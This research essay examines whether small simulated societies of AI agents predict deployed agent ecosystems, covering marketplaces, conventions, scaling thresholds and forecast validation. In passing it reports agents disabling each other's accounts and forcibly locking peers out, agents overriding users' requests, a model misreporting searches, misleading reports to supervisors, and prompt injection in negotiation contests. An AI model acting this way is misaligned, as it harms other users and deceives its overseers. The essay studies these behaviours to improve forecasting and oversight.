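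The organisers do not mention any agents colluding against outsiders or manipulating the funding, though the plan had listed both as possible. The agents may have behaved well, or the stakes, a bucket hat and some 3D printer filament, may have been too small to give anyone much reason to cheat.

### Trade between strangers

All the people in Project Deal and the Agent Village were volunteers, and most had friendly relationships to protect. One Anthropic employee told Claude it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler" because the other traders were colleagues. Anthropic notes that companies may have very different incentives, including reasons to design offers that catch an agent's attention or trick it into unwanted actions.

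In a negotiation contest at MIT, entrants wrote prompts for agents that then bargained with each other. Walsh reports for MIT Sloan that warm agents tended to do better, while aggressive ones sometimes got strong terms but more often ended without a deal. Prompt injection could also be highly effective. Magentic Marketplace had already shown that such attacks can work. The contest shows that people will write them when they have something to gain, whereas colleagues trading ping-pong balls would have had no good reason to.

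Commercial use has begun, but the available evidence covers only parts of it. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), the report on the contest, notes that Walmart already uses an automated system to negotiate supplier contracts on a scale that human negotiators couldn't manage, though the supplier may still be a person. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that hold cryptocurrency wallets and operate as independent economic actors, so some agents can already pay without a bank or a card.

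ERC-8004, a registry on the Ethereum blockchain where agents can establish an identity and collect feedback, is one public record of who deals with whom. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis on an Ethereum research forum, found that interactions between registered agents were rare and that most feedback came from ordinary user accounts. Agents may trade elsewhere without leaving feedback, and a private marketplace between firms would not appear in this registry.

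Liability could change behaviour further as such trade grows. Anthropic says that legal and policy frameworks for agents that transact on people's behalf do not yet exist. Microsoft Research suggests holding these agents to standards like those for lawyers and financial advisers, who owe their clients care, loyalty and confidentiality. If firms have to pay for their agents' mistakes, they will probably supervise them more closely and require approval for large purchases. Results from Pan and colleagues suggest that such oversight could bring better deals but also more misleading reports to supervisors. A simulation of agents trading unsupervised would then be a poor guide to the largest transactions.

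## Speed and scale: what small, turn-based simulations miss

Most simulated societies have between two and a few hundred agents, and many let them act one at a time. Even in Project Deal, software chose which agent could act next. Deployed agents could number in the millions, and each acts as soon as it is ready. A small simulation still gives a good forecast if a larger population does more of the same, but not if the outcome changes past a threshold, such as a certain group size or share of the population.

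### How agents settle on a name, and how a few can change it

The naming experiment that Barrie and Törnberg criticised contains a threshold of this sort. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) usually used 24 agents. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name (in practice a letter) from a randomly ordered list. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. An agent sees only its last five encounters, and its prompt does not mention a wider population, so it has no reason to seek agreement with anyone but its current partner.

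Populations choosing from a list of ten names still settled on a single one, and for three of the four models they did so by round 15. Populations of 200 agents took about as long as smaller ones, so a small simulation would have been a good guide on this question.

The winning name is harder to predict. When the list had only two names, Q and M, agents with no memory showed no significant preference, but whole populations favoured M. The researchers then took populations in which every agent used one name and added committed agents, which always used the other. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that converted the rest.

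| Model | Runs that settled on M, of 40 | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None: Q collapsed by itself |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

In similar experiments with people, the critical share was about 25%, which would be a poor forecast for most of these models. The Llama 3 row is not strictly comparable with the others, because those agents remembered only three encounters and the researchers did only three runs. The evidence that Claude populations favour M is weak, because a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would occur about one time in twelve if neither name had an advantage.

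Because of the threshold, small differences in a simulation's design can change its result. In a population of 24 agents running on Claude, four committed agents don't overturn the old name within the test's 30 rounds, but five do. A researcher who tried only four would conclude that the convention was secure.

For Llama 3.1, Ashery and colleagues traced the preference for M to how agents respond to failure. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85% of the time. When M and Q were swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45% of the time. This asymmetry appears only after agents have had two encounters. They chose M 50.8% of the time on their first move, 48.7% on their second and 56.3% on their third, so a forecast based on the second move would have wrongly predicted that Q would win.

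*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) varied population size in a simple coordination game. The effect of size was nonlinear and differed between language models. Above a critical size, chance stopped mattering and the simulations converged on the result that a mathematical model predicted from the starting conditions. Small simulations can therefore also make an outcome look more uncertain than it would be in a large population.

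### The size at which agreement fails

In the naming game, an agent meets one partner at a time. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) studies agents that see everyone at once. Half the agents start with one meaningless opinion and half with another. At each step, one agent receives a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, then chooses which opinion to support.

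If $N_+$ agents hold the first opinion and $N_-$ hold the second, the group's average opinion is $m = (N_+ - N_-)/N$, which runs from −1 to 1. For nearly all the models tested, the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

The number $\beta$, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At $\beta = 0$ the agent picks either side with equal probability, and at very high values it always joins the larger side.

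When $\beta$ is below 1, any majority tends to disappear. Above 1, a majority can last, but the group becomes unanimous within a reasonable time only if $\beta$ exceeds about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$. A rough derivation shows why this second threshold rises with group size. In a unanimous group, each agent dissents with probability about $e^{-2\beta}$ on its turn, so a round in which every agent takes one turn produces about $N e^{-2\beta}$ dissenters. That number is below one only if $\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$.

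For most models, $\beta$ also fell as the group grew, so the two lines eventually crossed. De Marzo and colleagues put the critical group size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size they tested. In one simulation, 150 Llama 3 agents had to split whenever they failed to agree, and they kept splitting until the groups were small enough to be stable.

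An example with invented values of $\beta$ shows how this can reverse a trend. Suppose that 60% of agents prefer one of two equally good data formats, so that $m = 0.2$, and that all the agents reconsider once per round. In a group of 20, let $\beta$ be 2. The share choosing the majority format in the next round is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(2 \times 0.2) + 1\right] = 0.69$$

In a group of 500, let $\beta$ have fallen to 0.8. The share is now

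$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(0.8 \times 0.2) + 1\right] = 0.58$$

Repeating the calculation gives the average course of each group.

| Round | Majority share, 20 agents | Majority share, 500 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 58% |
| 2 | 82% | 56% |
| 3 | 93% | 55% |

The small group is moving toward a common standard and the large one toward an even split, although both follow the same formula from the same starting point. A forecast for the large group based only on the small one would get both the direction and the size of the change wrong.

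### Whether newer models still have a limit

The critical sizes above come from models from 2023 and 2024, and later work suggests that the limit is disappearing. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* measured $\beta$ for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, $\beta$ stayed level or rose slightly, and the agents' built-in preference for one opinion tended to weaken. A large group of these agents would therefore be at least as likely as a small one to get stuck on a bad opinion.

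*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated De Marzo and colleagues' measurement with six models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even a slight majority at every group size, and DeepSeek's $\beta$ stayed at about 1.9. For GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3, $\beta$ declined as groups grew. Itkin put GPT-4o's critical size at about 900, far above the earlier estimate of 80.

Part of that gap comes from different definitions of consensus. Itkin checks only whether $\beta$ stays above 1, and concludes that DeepSeek groups have no critical size. If consensus means unanimity, a $\beta$ of 1.9 is enough for only about 45 agents. A much larger DeepSeek group would settle with about 97% on one side and keep producing dissenters. That much agreement would be enough for a shared data format, but not for a safety rule that a single agent can break.

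Itkin attributes the older models' limit to difficulty in reading long lists. When the prompt gave GPT-4o the totals for each opinion, the decline in $\beta$ disappeared. But GPT-4o also identified the more common opinion equally well at every size when that was its only task. This suggests that the model could read the list but didn't use it when choosing a side, which fits De Marzo and colleagues' finding that counting ability did not explain the decline. Under either explanation, a platform that shows agents a tally could remove a limit observed in a simulation that used raw lists.

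What agents see also determines whether researchers can scale up a small simulation with little computing power. Itkin replaces each agent with a simple formula, fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand of the model's answers, and then runs the formula for any number of agents on a laptop. If every agent reacts to the same population-wide figure, the error from treating them all as one average agent shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of agents, so a hundred times as many agents means a tenth of the error. If agents react to their own community or neighbours, that error stops shrinking or even grows as more agents are added.

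A forecaster could therefore extrapolate more safely for agents that consult one public ranking than for agents that bargain in private. The number of agents that affect one another also matters more than the total number. Moltbook's archive recorded 175,021 agents, but most hardly ever replied to each other.

### Acting at the same time

Timing can change an outcome even if the number of agents and their rules stay the same. Suppose that 60 agents are using one server and 40 are using another, and that each agent moves whenever the other server is less busy. If they take turns and see the latest figures, ten agents move, the load is even and everyone stops. If they all check at once, all 60 move, the second server has 100 users and the first has none. At the next check all 100 move back, and so on without end. A simulation that lets agents take turns would report a well-balanced system.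 (This example is illustrative and does not come from the studies.)

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes real agents crowding a shared system. Researchers asked the agents to manage jobs for a computer system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

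Agents can interact much faster than people, even though a language model usually needs seconds to produce an answer. As the queue experiment shows, an agent can write a script once and leave it running at machine speed. If a person takes one minute to notice such a script and stop it, it has already sent 1,800 requests. A simulation in which each agent has one action per turn excludes this behaviour.

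Resources can also run out before agents have agreed on how to share them. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 agents on GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in the real-time computer game Minecraft, trying to build a thriving civilisation. In the first 90 seconds, they felled almost every tree within reach of their starting point. They sent about 5,900 messages in all and later kept a ration ledger, wrote rules and issued permits, but by then they were short of food and living in crowded shelters. In a turn-based simulation with a discussion before each round of tree-felling, the agents might have made rules in time.

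The same agents treated Ada, the first name in their directory, as their leader. The first-offer advantage in Magentic Marketplace similarly favored whoever happened to come first.

### Mistakes that many agents share

Simultaneous action is more dangerous when the agents think alike. In an early version of an Anthropic experiment where agents built a game together, 30 agents running on the same model started at once, and 18 gave their code branches the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude, but still less than people do.

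Small simulations tend to hide shared errors. Suppose that each agent makes a serious mistake in a share $p$ of cases, and that the correlation between any two agents' mistakes is $\rho$. The share of $N$ agents that err together then varies from case to case with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\rho\right)}$$

Let $p$ be 1%. With ten agents, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to 4.3 percentage points, a difference that a researcher with a handful of runs would miss. With 1,000 agents, it rises from 0.3 to 3.2 points, a tenfold increase. The average share of agents that make the mistake is 1% in every case. An insurer who relied on that average would hold enough money for an ordinary month and far too little for the month in which a large group of agents failed together. (The correlation is invented, and nobody has published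 one for deployed agents.)

### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets had fast automated traders long before companies had language-model agents, and one episode shows how quickly such traders can amplify each other. On 6 May 2010, a trader began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used a program set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

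That rule is reasonable if heavy trading means many buyers. But FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report's finding that high-frequency traders were rapidly passing the same contracts back and forth. Their trades raised volume without adding lasting buyers, and under the 9% rule higher volume meant faster selling. The futures fell by about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., and the most intense minute followed.

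The trouble then spread to individual shares. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) explains that many automated systems paused, as they were designed to do when prices moved too far. Each pause protected the firm that made it, but together they removed buyers from the market when they were most needed. Testing any of these systems alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

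Regulators responded to the May 2010 flash crash with automatic circuit breakers, which stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves by 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). A marketplace for agents could similarly limit how many requests or purchases an agent makes per minute, and a simulation could test the limit as long as it ran in real time.

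The 2010 crash is an imperfect analogy. Its trading programs followed fixed rules, whereas a language model may notice that something is wrong and stop, or may invent a new tactic that makes things worse. A single price connected the traders, while agents that book travel and agents that review contracts may have nothing in common except their model. Exchanges could halt all trading in a share, and investigators could study detailed records of that day's trades, but no one can do either for agents spread across thousands of companies. Euromoney's *Securities trading* also reports that the official explanation of the crash did not convince everyone in the industry. The crash is good evidence that harmless-looking programs can interact badly within minutes, but it can't be used to estimate how often language-model agents will do so.

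### A thousand agents with one goal

By late 2026, developers were running teams of real agents far larger than most simulated societies. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led and the other 999 helped. The researchers supplied 60 statements to prove and 47 results from an earlier proof, but no plan for dividing the work. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the team shared a code repository and a database in which agents claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work.

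Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the earlier proof, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days with a researcher's direction and a special platform for organising the mathematics. The comparison does not show what the additional agents contributed, because the larger team also had a newer model and started from those 47 results.

The most useful detail for a forecaster is that when the agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The researchers had to stop or restart those runs. This limit was unrelated to how the agents treated each other, and a simulation of ten agents would not have revealed it. Running the agents on separate machines removed the limit, and the database could process simultaneous entries from all 1,000 agents without mixing them up. Deployed agents from different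 firms could hit similar limits, because they will often share websites and services that nobody designed for such use.

Larger teams of agents can also get in each other's way. In Anthropic's 12-hour game-building experiment, the share of proposed code changes that were completed and made it into the game fell as teams grew from 10 to 80 agents. The fall was steep for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose 80-agent teams proposed 876 and 980 changes and completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams completed most of theirs, but mainly because the agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed their changes. A test with ten agents would have understated the differences between the models.

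### Why one large team is not an ecosystem

All 1,000 agents in the Fermat team ran on one model and worked for one principal. They had a common goal, and none could gain from another's failure. They also had a lead to settle questions and automatic proof checking. Software checked every command before it ran, and the agents had no internet access. The experiment shows that agents can coordinate at this scale when someone aligns their interests and controls their environment, which no one does for a deployed agent ecosystem.

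Dividing the same work among several principals can by itself worsen the results. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four environments in which simulated users shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests.

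The remedies depended on the task. A designated leader and clear priorities helped when agents shared a budget. For food orders, Paliskara and colleagues blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages, which fixed more failed orders than retrying did. Some orders had therefore failed because an agent acted before it knew what the others wanted.

Openly conflicting instructions produce worse behaviour, even among three agents. Anthropic had three agents running the same model rewrite a shared program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon came to believe that the others were sabotaging them. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

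In some runs with Mythos models, one agent locked the others out by force before restoring their access and making peace. A supervisor who checked only the result after four hours would have seen three cooperative agents.

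## How a simulation's forecast could be checked against deployment

A result from a simulated society becomes a forecast about deployed agents when someone states what deployment data would prove it wrong. "Agents tend to accept the first offer" is too vague to test, because almost every market will contain some agents that accept it and some that don't.

### What a forecast has to state

Suppose a researcher has run a simulated market like Microsoft's and wants to forecast a real one. A testable forecast would need the following parts, illustrated here with invented details.

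| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Share of completed purchases in which the buyer's agent took the first offer it received |
| Population | All purchases on one named marketplace in which buyer and seller have different owners |
| Date | 1 to 28 March 2027 |
| Prediction and error range | 70%, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 55% and 80% |
| Record | An entry in a public registry, made before the researcher sees any data from March |

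Leaving out any of these makes a failed forecast easier to explain away. If the population isn't fixed, for instance, the researcher can later exclude owners whose agents compared offers. The entry should also specify what happens if a developer replaces a major model in mid-March.

A forecast can be tested even if it doesn't give a percentage. A forecast that one model will cheat more often than another is wrong if the order is reversed in deployment. A forecast that a behaviour can occur can be rejected only if an adequate search doesn't find it, so the forecaster has to say how large a search would be enough. For example, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used samples of about 100,000 conversations, which is enough for a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of conversations.

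A forecast should also be more accurate than a simple baseline, such as last month's figure. For a mixed population, another baseline is the average result from single-model societies, although it would have predicted the results of Emergence World's mixed town poorly.

### Partial resemblance and statistical correction

Researchers who use language models in place of people face the same validation problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) compares the ways they justify this substitution, and the comparison also applies to simulations of deployed agents.

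Many researchers show that simulated and real results agree in some respects, then trust the simulation in related cases where they have no real data. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation. It is risky because agreement in one respect is weak evidence of agreement in another. Hullman and colleagues cite an analysis of 156 studies, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people but also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

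Even a high rate of agreement can hide a serious bias. In another example they cite, a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, yet an estimate based on its labels was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This happens when the errors are correlated with what the researcher is studying. A simulated market could get the average price right but make weak models look better than they are and strong ones look worse, and so understate the value of a better agent.

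Statistical correction instead measures the simulation's error on a small sample of real cases and adds it back:

$$\hat{\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i)}_{\text{simulated average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)}_{\text{average error on matched cases}}$$

Here $f(X)$ is the outcome the simulation gives for case $X$, and $Y_i$ is what actually happened in case $i$. The simulation runs on a large number $N$ of cases, while real outcomes are available for only $n$ of them or for a separate small sample. The simulation doesn't have to be accurate, but the cases with real outcomes must represent the same population as the large set, and the researcher must not have used them to build the simulation.

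### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A marketplace wants to know how much buyers' agents overpay, compared with the cheapest equivalent offer. In 10,000 simulated purchases, they overpay by $4.00 on average. The marketplace then picks 100 real purchases at random and simulates each of them. The real agents overpaid by $5.50 on average and the simulated ones by $4.20, a difference of $1.30. The corrected estimate is

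$$4.00 + 1.30 = 5.30 \text{ dollars}$$

If the simulated amounts have a standard deviation of $6 and the differences between real and simulated amounts one of $4, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{6^2}{10{,}000} + \frac{4^2}{100}} = 0.40 \text{ dollars}$$

which gives a 95% interval of $4.51 to $6.09. Without the correction, the 10,000 simulated purchases would have given $3.88 to $4.12, a very narrow interval in the wrong place. The 100 real purchases alone, if their standard deviation is also $6, would have given $4.32 to $6.68. Adding the simulation is worth about as much here as collecting another 120 real purchases.

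The gain is large because the simulation in this example predicts individual purchases well. In one study of moral decisions that Hullman and colleagues discuss, adding 100,000 simulated answers to 10,000 human ones helped no more than adding 1,275 human answers would have. Simulations may predict agents better than they predict people, since they can run the same model as the agents, but the gain will depend on how well they predict individual cases.

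### When the correction fails

The interval of $4.51 to $6.09 describes the agents that made the 100 real purchases. Suppose half of all purchases next month come from agents on a new model, for which the simulation overstates overpayment by $0.70. The simulation would then understate overpayment by an average of $0.30 instead of $1.30. If the simulated average is still $4.00, the true figure will be $4.30, outside the interval. Collecting more purchases from the original agents would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

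An unrepresentative sample also distorts the corrected estimate. If owners share only the logs of agents that did well, the average difference might be $0.40, and the corrected estimate would be $4.40. Researchers can reweight the sample if they know how likely each purchase was to enter it, but reweighting cannot recover the behaviour of owners who never share anything.

The formula for the standard error also assumes that the cases are independent, which is doubtful for agents that trade with one another or run on the same model. If the errors in any two of the 100 real purchases have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error rises from $0.40 to $1.32 and the interval widens to between $2.71 and $7.89. More purchases from the same market would barely narrow it. The researcher would need data from other markets or other months, but a whole ecosystem may have only one market and one month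 of data.

### A bank's customer-service agents

Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, compared simulated and real conversations with four successive versions of an agent that the digital bank Nubank had used to answer questions about card deliveries. For each version, the researchers took 1,000 real conversations that they had not used to set up the simulator, and generated 250 in which a language model played the customer and software faked the results of the agent's tool calls. Another model graded all the conversations on five criteria, such as whether the agent had checked the delivery data.

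The simulator, a commercial product called Snowglobe, identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle. The correlation between simulated and real failure scores was 0.74. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random ranking of four versions would do at least as well one time in six. Two of the researchers work for Snowglobe's maker.

A simpler simulator, in which GPT-5.6 Sol played the customers with less planning, ranked the best version last. The agents tested were the same, so the design of the simulated customers and tools was enough to reverse the result.

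Snowglobe's simulated customers were not especially realistic. They wrote 50 words or fewer in 22% of conversations, compared with 89% for real customers, and seven experts could tell real from simulated conversations 77% of the time. A simulation can therefore rank agents fairly well without closely resembling reality, and a close resemblance doesn't guarantee that its results will be reliable.

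The live tests at Nubank support the simulation's forecasts less than their size suggests. In simulation, a new agent for managing cards transferred customers to a human unnecessarily in 16.0% of conversations, compared with 22.4% for its first draft. In a live test, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the older card-delivery agent. The simulation and the live test used different baselines and measured different outcomes, so the live result shows that the new agent was an improvement but doesn't check the simulated figure. The live tests also covered only candidates that had passed the simulated screening, so they can't show whether the screening rejected any good ones. The simulation used fake tools, so it could not test whether the bank's own systems would respond as expected.

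### Desk lamps in Cairo

In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) instead built a simulation from a real attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol managed two human workers in Cairo by chat and had five shifts and 7,000 Egyptian pounds to make as many USB desk lamps as possible, but it made only two. Each lamp needed a phone stand, yet the model bought only one of the five in a shop. It also sent parts to a technician 75 minutes away for wiring.

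In the simulation, another copy of the model plays the workers, the shops and the city, using the chat records and a file of facts about prices, stock and travel times. The simulated manager delivered an average of 1.0 lamps over five trials and often repeated mistakes from the real deployment. But the simulation covers only the first two shifts, and the real manager had not finished any lamps by then, so the fairer comparison is with 0 lamps, not 2. The simulated manager also had an earlier deadline, which may have made it finish sooner.

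Ahmed and Khalil compared eight kinds of setback, such as shops lacking an item, and found that the simulated and real rates overlapped for six. The test is lenient because some real rates are based on as few as two cases, and the simulator had instructions to match them. In the simulation, all 44 long car rides ran late, compared with 4 out of 6 in Cairo.

They also prove a limit on how far simulated and real scores can differ:

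$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max} \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_t]$$

$J$ is the average score, $R_{\max}$ the highest possible score, and $\varepsilon_t$ the simulator's error at step $t$, averaged over the situations that the agent reaches in the real world. Errors about shops that the agent never visits therefore don't count, but an agent on another model may visit those shops. The limit is hard to use in practice. If a trial has 200 steps with an error of 1% each, the errors sum to 2, and the formula guarantees only that the scores differ by no more than twice the maximum, which is true of any two scores. A society of many agents would have far more steps.

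Ahmed and Khalil say they have no evidence that scores in Memphis predict performance with real workers, but their results suggest a good test. The simulated manager delivered an average of 9.2 lamps when given a one-page hint about where to buy parts and who could wire them. Someone could register that figure as a forecast, hire workers in Cairo for two shifts and give the real manager the same hint.

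### A registered forecast that was scored

None of the simulated societies discussed above came with a registered forecast about deployed agents that someone later scored, though such forecasts may exist elsewhere. The closest case is a forecast about a single model, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer from each and had GPT-5.4 write a new one.

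The researchers registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and specified that they would measure the outcomes between 7 and 21 days after it. They revised the forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. To score a predicted rate $p$ when $K$ of $N$ real answers showed the behaviour, they used

$$-\big[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

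where lower is better. If 30 of 1,000 answers are bad, for example, a forecast of 2% scores 137 and a forecast of 1% scores 148.

On average, the simulation scored no better than the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, though it did better in 11 of the 20 categories. It was more useful for categories whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, where its forecast was closer in eight of 11. The simulation also outperformed estimates based on deliberately difficult prompts, but the researchers don't treat that comparison as confirmed because they corrected errors after seeing the outcomes.

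The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite answers in conversations from its own deployment. The model and the kinds of conversation were the same as in reality, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. This difference is a direct measurement of the world error in the argument from shared nature. World error accounted for most of the largest misses, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

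Researchers could test a simulated society by replaying a live market with the same agents before changing any of them. Williams and colleagues used a similar method on recorded conversations, but they replaced only one answer at a time. In a market, the other agents would react to the new answer, so the recorded conversation would soon stop matching what they did next.

Developers already publish results that could serve as forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI could test this as a forecast by setting a date and an error range in advance, then publishing the same ratio from real use.

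### Who holds the records

The companies that develop or run agents hold most of the data that such tests need. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations but published only overall rates. Their main study also left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex and traffic from other companies' software, where agents are most likely to meet each other. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 252,557 recorded sessions of coding and personal-assistant agents at ByteDance in *TraceDance*. They removed identifying details before the research but did not release the sessions, so outsiders cannot reproduce their tests.

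Those tests also show why access to selected records isn't enough. Min and colleagues chose moments at which a deployed agent had behaved badly and had nine other models take the next step. The models responded appropriately only 26.7% of the time on average. This result is useful for judging how models handle difficult moments, but it doesn't measure how often such moments arise, so nobody could use it to correct a forecast of frequency.

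Developers say they keep conversations to themselves mainly for privacy. Sheahan and Carroll tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. Forecasts based on it were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. But for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others.

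Consent can work on a small scale. The workers in Cairo agreed, item by item, to the use of their messages, and Ahmed and Khalil published an edited record that includes the model's transcript. A firm would find it harder to agree to this, because a purchasing agent's logs could reveal what the firm is willing to pay and what its suppliers charge. When agents from two firms interact, each firm may also have only its own agent's instructions and reasoning, so neither can reconstruct the whole exchange.

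A forecaster may not need to see a firm's deployment logs. The forecaster could register a prediction and the exact method of measurement, and the firm could run that method on its own data and publish only the totals. An independent auditor would have to check a sample, since the firm has an interest in the result. A marketplace could also require firms to take part as a condition of entry, so that firms with badly behaved agents could not opt out.
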